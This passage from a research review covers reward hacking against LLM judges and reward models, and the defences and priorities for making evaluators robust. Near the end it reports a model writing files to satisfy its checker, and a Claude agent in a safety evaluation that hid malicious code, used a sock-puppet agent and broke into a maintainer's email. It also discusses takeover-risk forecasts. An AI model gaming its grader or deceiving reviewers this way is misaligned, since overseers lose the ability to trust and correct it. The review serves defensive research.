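|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
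| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The Auditor did best on all three measures without making the policy less useful, but the policy still gamed programming tests almost five times as often as before training. Beigi and colleagues think Adv-RM did worse because its two reward models had the same biases from their training data, so they did not disagree about these exploits.

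They also argue that a policy can eventually get around a retrained reward model, whereas the Auditor checks every response throughout training. But they freeze the Auditor before the second policy starts, so it is also a fixed target. It misclassified 4% to 9% of responses of each kind. If the exploits it missed have something in common, a longer training run could find and amplify them.

An Auditor also works better when it is trained on the kind of exploit it will face. One trained only on sycophancy cut the gaming of programming tests from 61% to 48%, while one trained on programming cut it to 20%.

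### A paying user and a policy

The operator can restrict the information that a paying user needs from the evaluator, but can't withhold the reward from which a policy gets its information, because training requires it.

| Defence | Against a paying user | Against a policy in training |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding scores | Slows a direct search; does little against copying or transfer | A yes-or-no reward is enough to learn an exploit |
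| Rate limits and bans | Restrict long searches, but not short ones | Do not apply, because the operator submits every output |
| Secret or rotating judge | Helps if other judges do not share the error | Secrecy has no effect; rotation works like an average of the judges |
| Detecting similar queries | Stops standard attacks; adapted ones cost slightly more | Does not restrict the policy, but could reveal that its answers have become alike |
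| Retraining on adversarial responses | Removes some errors; its effect on paying attackers is untested | Two to three times as many steps of improvement |
| Ensemble | Blocks errors that only a few members make | Slows reward hacking |
| Penalty for leaving the base policy | Does not apply | Limits both exploits and genuine improvement |
| Auditor | Could screen submissions, but this is untested | Reduces the kinds of exploit it has practised on |

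Adding noise to the verdicts does not stop a policy trained on them from learning exploits. If the operator reverses 20% of verdicts at random, the difference in acceptance rate between any two kinds of answer shrinks to 60% of its former size. This slows the learning of correct answers as much as the learning of exploits. A paying user has to repeat queries to average out the same noise, which costs money and may attract attention.

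Rotating judges has a similar limit. If one judge in four always accepts an exploit and the others never do, the exploit earns an average reward of 0.25. On problems where fewer than a quarter of the policy's answers pass, 0.25 is still above the average reward, so training reinforces the exploit.

Repairing an evaluator's errors helps more against policies than against users. A search like Adv-RM's tends to find errors that a policy can reach by small steps from its ordinary responses, but a user can submit text that no policy would write, and can get it from someone who has already done the search.

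## Arguments about which robustness to work on first

Few defences help equally against a paying user and a policy in training, so an operator with a limited budget has to choose which to defend against first. Some researchers have argued for preparing for an attacker who knows everything, others for real attackers, and others for the model that the evaluator helps to train. Many developers instead assume that their evaluators will sometimes fail, and they try to limit the damage.

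### An attacker who knows everything

Kerckhoffs's principle, an 1883 rule of cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, apply it to machine learning. They allow the defender a small secret, such as an encryption key, but only if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which demonstrates attacks on seven defences, sets a lower minimum, under which a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training algorithm and submit queries.

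An evaluator's weights are a poor secret by these standards. Replacing them means retraining the evaluator or switching to another one, and a public model may already share the evaluator's errors. The weights can also leak. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on people's ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), raised this risk with Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. He thinks that if a leading AI company held back a very powerful system for safety reasons, there is a good chance that the system or the techniques behind it would leak or be stolen. He was talking about the companies' most capable models, which also serve as judges.

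Carlini and colleagues also argue that random testing cannot find rare errors. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but a deliberate search might find one quickly.

Some researchers conclude that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness, but not the reverse. This is logically sound, because if an evaluator wrongly accepts nothing in a set of inputs S, nobody can find a wrongly accepted input in S, whatever they know. In practice, though, a white-box test can miss an error inside S, and a policy can produce an input outside S.

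Both problems could explain why the gradient attack failed on the Qwen process reward model, which a policy later exploited completely. A search that finds an error shows only that the evaluator is at least that bad, and a search that fails doesn't show how good it is. The gradient tests in Tiwari and colleagues therefore don't establish worst-case bounds, although the paper describes them that way. According to the checklist in Carlini and colleagues, attacks without gradients should almost always do worse than attacks with them, so a reversal suggests that the gradient attack isn't working properly.

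A simpler test that needed no gradients had shown signs of the weakness. When Tiwari and colleagues deleted the question and left only the solution, the Qwen model's score fell by an average of just 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model whose score barely changes when the question is missing might well reward an opening line that would fit any question, which is what the policy learned to write. This connection is easier to see in hindsight. Tiwari and colleagues recommend stress-testing a reward model by training a policy against it before relying on it.

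A powerful search can also find errors that a policy would be unlikely to reach. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to look for high-scoring responses that are not human language. A policy that starts from ordinary prose may never write anything like them, although a user could paste them in. White-box tests are therefore good at proving that an evaluator has errors but a poor guide to which errors training will exploit.

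### Attackers who exist

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, start from what real attackers want and how else they could get it. Most of the defence papers they surveyed assumed an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only very slightly. They could not find a real system whose attackers would face that restriction. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture because viewers won't mind, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

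Defending against the wrong attacker can leave a classifier vulnerable to simple attacks. One test used a classifier of handwritten digits that no one had broken under the usual rule, which limits attackers to small pixel changes. The attack drew a straight line at a random angle across each picture. It needed a median of six queries to cause an error and used no information about the weights.

This approach also accounts for penalties. A social network might ban a user for uploading one pornographic picture, so Gilmer and colleagues think it may be reasonable to assume that an attacker can make only a few queries. They also point out that users can report whatever the filter misses, which makes a weak filter more tolerable.

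One of the authors, Ian Goodfellow, who also co-wrote the paper by Carlini and colleagues, suggests choosing a defence by how often attackers appear. Suppose a share a of inputs comes from attackers. A defence lowers the error rate on those inputs by G but raises it on ordinary inputs by L. It reduces total errors if

aG > (1 − a)L.

In his example, the defence is worthwhile once attackers supply 7.1% of the inputs, which means G is about 13 times L. This threshold treats all errors as equally harmful. If one missed attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to about 0.08%.

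The two approaches differ on whether making an attack slower or more expensive counts as robustness. According to *Obfuscated Gradients*, a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one has not increased robustness. An operator facing spammers might disagree, but only if the added expense exceeds what the spammer stands to gain. A tenfold increase would raise the price of the $0.10 search against Jev to $1, which would deter few people with a reason to try it.

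Setting priorities by known attackers is risky because operators may not notice the careful ones. Operators can also become too confident if they test only a few known attacks. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) examines PAI Judge, a commercial evaluation service from Alibaba that scores answers from 0 to 10. In the example tested, standard attacks barely changed the scores, and a search guided by the returned scores did not reliably raise them. But a composite attack produced overall scores from about 4 to 8, depending on the length of the input, and from about 1 to 8 on a second version of the service.

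A policy in training is also a real attacker, and its attempts need no extra resources. Goodfellow's formula doesn't fit this case well, because a, the share of inputs that are attacks, changes during training. Exploits may make up less than 1% of the policy's outputs at the start and nearly all of them a few hundred steps later.

### The model that the evaluator helps to train

Gleave, in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, sets out the case for worrying most about this policy. The research nonprofit FAR.AI published it in 2023 as an agenda for its own work. The argument runs as follows:

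1. Every current machine-learning system that does a non-trivial task is probably exploitable by an attacker with moderate resources.
2. Greater ability doesn't reliably fix this. KataGo plays Go better than any human, but researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of KataGo's computing budget that beat it in 97% of games.
3. Most plans for making a powerful AI system safe use helper models to train it or check it.
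4. If a helper supplies the training signal, training rewards the main system for exploiting the helper's errors.
5. The main system will therefore probably learn to exploit the helper instead of learning what its developers wanted.

The second step matters because people might expect robustness to improve as models become more capable. Gleave chose Go as a hard test because programs for two-player games are designed to withstand an opponent. Letting KataGo search further ahead helped, but a later version of the attack still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Gleave accepts that results from Go may not apply elsewhere.

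The FAR.AI agenda gives several safety methods subjective ratings based on how much ability and incentive the main system would have to exploit the helper.

| Method | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| AI models help people judge work that is too hard for them alone | Medium | High | High |
| The main system imitates human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
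| An imitating model consults copies of itself on harder questions | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that audit the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Gleave gives a 20% chance that researchers will solve robustness before AI transforms society, 45% that they will solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never will. "Solved" here means only that nobody can in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe.

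With odds like these, Gleave does not recommend putting most of the effort into making helpers robust. The agenda prefers methods that still work when a helper fails:

- Keep the main system away from helpers that don't need to supply its training signal, so that it cannot practise on them.
- Use several independent checks of different kinds, so that at least one is likely to raise an alarm.
- Start with a model that imitates people, and add only a limited amount of optimization for reward.
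- Periodically return the main system to an earlier checkpoint and continue training with the updated overseer. The overseer then only has to avoid falling for the same trick twice.

The last proposal would also help with detection. If the newly trained system behaves very differently from the old one, the old one may have been exploiting the previous overseer. But an operator might need many resets, because the policies in Lyu and colleagues' study soon found a new exploit after one was blocked.

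### Replies to the FAR.AI argument

One reply is that ordinary RLHF can tolerate a weak reward model because developers can keep collecting human ratings while the policy trains. If the policy starts exploiting the reward model, raters will mark down the bad answers, and the reward model will learn from those ratings. It only has to be right about what the current policy writes, not about every possible input. Poor robustness would then mean that developers need more ratings, but larger models have tended to need fewer.

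Gleave accepts part of this, but notes that the policy may find exploits faster than people can correct them. A few rounds of correction may be enough if each correction fixes a whole class of errors, but if people have to correct almost every exploit separately, the reward model saves them little work compared with supplying the reward directly.

Experiments offer some support for each side. Bukharin and colleagues retrained the reward model, and two rounds of this repair were enough to stop their search, which supports the reply. Lyu and colleagues only blocked a known pattern, and others quickly replaced it, which counts against the reply. Retraining, however, is closer to the kind of repair the reply refers to.

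The reply is weakest for work that people cannot judge. A rater can see that "Thought process:" doesn't solve a mathematics problem, but may not spot a subtle error in a long proof or a large program. Developers most want help from AI judges on this kind of work, where both the AI judge and the human rater can be wrong.

Another reply is that an exploited reward model usually produces obvious rubbish, so commercial pressure will lead developers to fix it. This fits the runs that collapsed into near-empty answers, but not the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released to the public. Exploits that produce answers people like are more dangerous than those that produce gibberish, because developers are under less commercial pressure to fix them.

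Another disagreement is about whether temporary exploitation leaves lasting damage. Correcting a policy might remove its tendency to exploit errors, or teach it to exploit errors that are harder to notice. Training runs that stop soon after the first exploit cannot show which happens.

### Living with imperfect evaluators

Developers already do some damage control. DeepSeek-AI limited how long its policy trained on helpfulness rewards, and OpenAI repaired its programming tests after a model learned to cheat on them. Such damage control needs a limit on optimization, a separate check that can reveal when the reward has stopped tracking quality, and a quick way to repair the evaluator.

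Stopping a run early to limit optimization also gives up genuine improvement. The separate check is therefore the most important part, because if it is reliable, the operator can train for longer and stop when quality falls.

But the check becomes less reliable if the operator keeps using it to choose between runs. Gleave expects companies to be reluctant to abandon an expensive model that fails one check. They are more likely to adjust the training and try again. Suppose every run produces a model that games its reward, and the check misses such a model 10% of the time. After seven runs, the chance that at least one bad model has passed is

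1 − 0.9⁷ = 52%.

The 52% figure assumes that the check's misses are independent across runs. If the same exploit reappears in each run and the check catches it once, it will probably catch it again. If the adjustments happen to favour an exploit that the check can't detect, the risk is higher than 52%. Keeping one check that isn't used to choose or adjust runs would help, provided the company is willing to act on a bad result.

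Quick repair works best when errors are easy to find and each failure does little harm. It therefore suits research runs, which a company can discard if they are ruined, better than content filters, because the company cannot recall a dangerous answer once the filter has let it through.

According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. This supports making these repairs now without relying on them indefinitely.

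### The same judge in three jobs

Al Masoud and colleagues note that developers use LLM judges for safety filtering, benchmarks and reinforcement learning. A single judge could do all three jobs and make the same errors in each.

| | Content filter | Leaderboard judge | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries available | A few flagged attempts per account | Thousands, if the judge is on sale | Tens of thousands to millions |
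| Feedback | Usually whether the message appeared | A score or preference, if the developer can query the judge | A reward for every output |
| Penalty for a failed attempt | A flag, and eventually a ban | A small fee | None, except that the policy becomes slightly less likely to repeat it |
| Access to similar models | Public filters, or the same filter through a developer account | Often the same model, for a fee | Not needed, though the policy and judge may be closely related |
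| Harm from one accepted exploit | From trivial to grave, depending on the message | Slight for one answer; a false ranking if the exploit works on many | Almost none at first, but training can turn it into a habit |

The number of attempts differs most. *Turning Bias into Bugs* allowed its attack, BITE, 25 interactions with the judge per answer. The researchers chose that limit to imitate realistic conditions, so it isn't a measurement of how many attempts real attackers can make. Each of the small training runs by Lyu and colleagues had 300 steps of 256 graded outputs, or 76,800 in total, which is about 3,000 times BITE's limit per answer.

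Suppose one attempt in a thousand triggers an error in the judge, and nobody knows in advance what the error is. A user who loses an account after ten flagged messages has about a 1% chance of getting a message past the judge. A leaderboard developer who can make 25 attempts per answer has about a 2.5% chance of success on each. On a benchmark with 805 questions, that would produce about 20 successes, which would barely change the ranking. But if the developer notices what the 20 have in common, the same trick may work on the other questions.

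In the training run, the error would produce about 77 undeserved rewards even if the policy never learned from them. Training also reinforces successful outputs without a developer having to notice them, because a reward on one question makes similar outputs more likely on others.

Even so, 77 rewards, or about 0.26 per step, might not be enough for the policy to learn the exploit. Every pattern that policies exploited in the main runs of Lyu and colleagues started at a far higher rate. If their timing rule holds at such low rates, this exploit would take over at around step 1,200. A 300-step experiment would miss it, but a much longer run could reach it, so a short stress test of a reward does not show that a long run will be safe.

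The comparison favours working on the training reward first if the choice depends on the number of attempts, but not always if it depends on harm. For a filter that blocks instructions for making weapons, one success could matter more than a ruined training run, and an attacker might be willing to spend months trying to achieve it. The standard set by Carlini and colleagues makes the most sense for such a filter. For a spam filter, the approach of Gilmer and colleagues is a better guide, because the operator only has to make spam unprofitable.

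### A policy that reasons about its grader

All of these calculations assume that a policy finds exploits by chance, but a policy that can work out how its grader behaves may find them on purpose. The unseeded policy of Lyu and colleagues almost never produced a known exploit. Suppose a more capable policy considers what the grader checks for and tries a shortcut in 2% of its outputs. If the grader always accepts the shortcut, the policy earns about five undeserved rewards per step, more than enough for the policies in those runs to have learned the shortcut.

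Some models already reason about how to satisfy a grader. In Thaman's 2026 benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked its work and wrote files to satisfy it. An operator can remove access to the program, but a model could still guess what a typical grader rewards.

Christiano described a more elaborate case in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute had given a Claude agent a challenge during a safety evaluation, and the agent posted malicious code on GitHub. When the software's maintainers obstructed it, the agent tried to hide what it had done. It created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued for accepting the code, and it broke into a maintainer's email.

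The agent was trying to get past human reviewers in a test of a finished model, so the case doesn't show that a policy will deceive its reward model during training. But it shows that a model can identify who has to approve its work and plan how to influence them, and it would need the same abilities to game a grader deliberately.

Such a model would change which defences are worth having. Hiding the judge's identity and instructions could start to help, because a reasoning policy would have fewer clues to work from. Measuring before training how often a policy produces known exploits would become less informative, because the policy could invent new ones later. A final check that supplies no reward would still have an advantage. Gleave notes that a model with long-term goals might try to fool it, but would have to do so with incomplete knowledge and without practice.

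More broadly, Christiano warns of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody who wants to stop them can (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. These are one expert's judgements, and experiments on near-empty answers and biased rubrics can't confirm or refute them.

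The forecast still affects which work should come first. If very capable systems are likely within a year or two, a research programme that needs a decade to make evaluators robust will finish too late to help with them. Stress tests, better graders and independent checks could help sooner. Christiano also wants the companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their weights and research secrets, because otherwise a company that sees its models going wrong may be unable to slow down.
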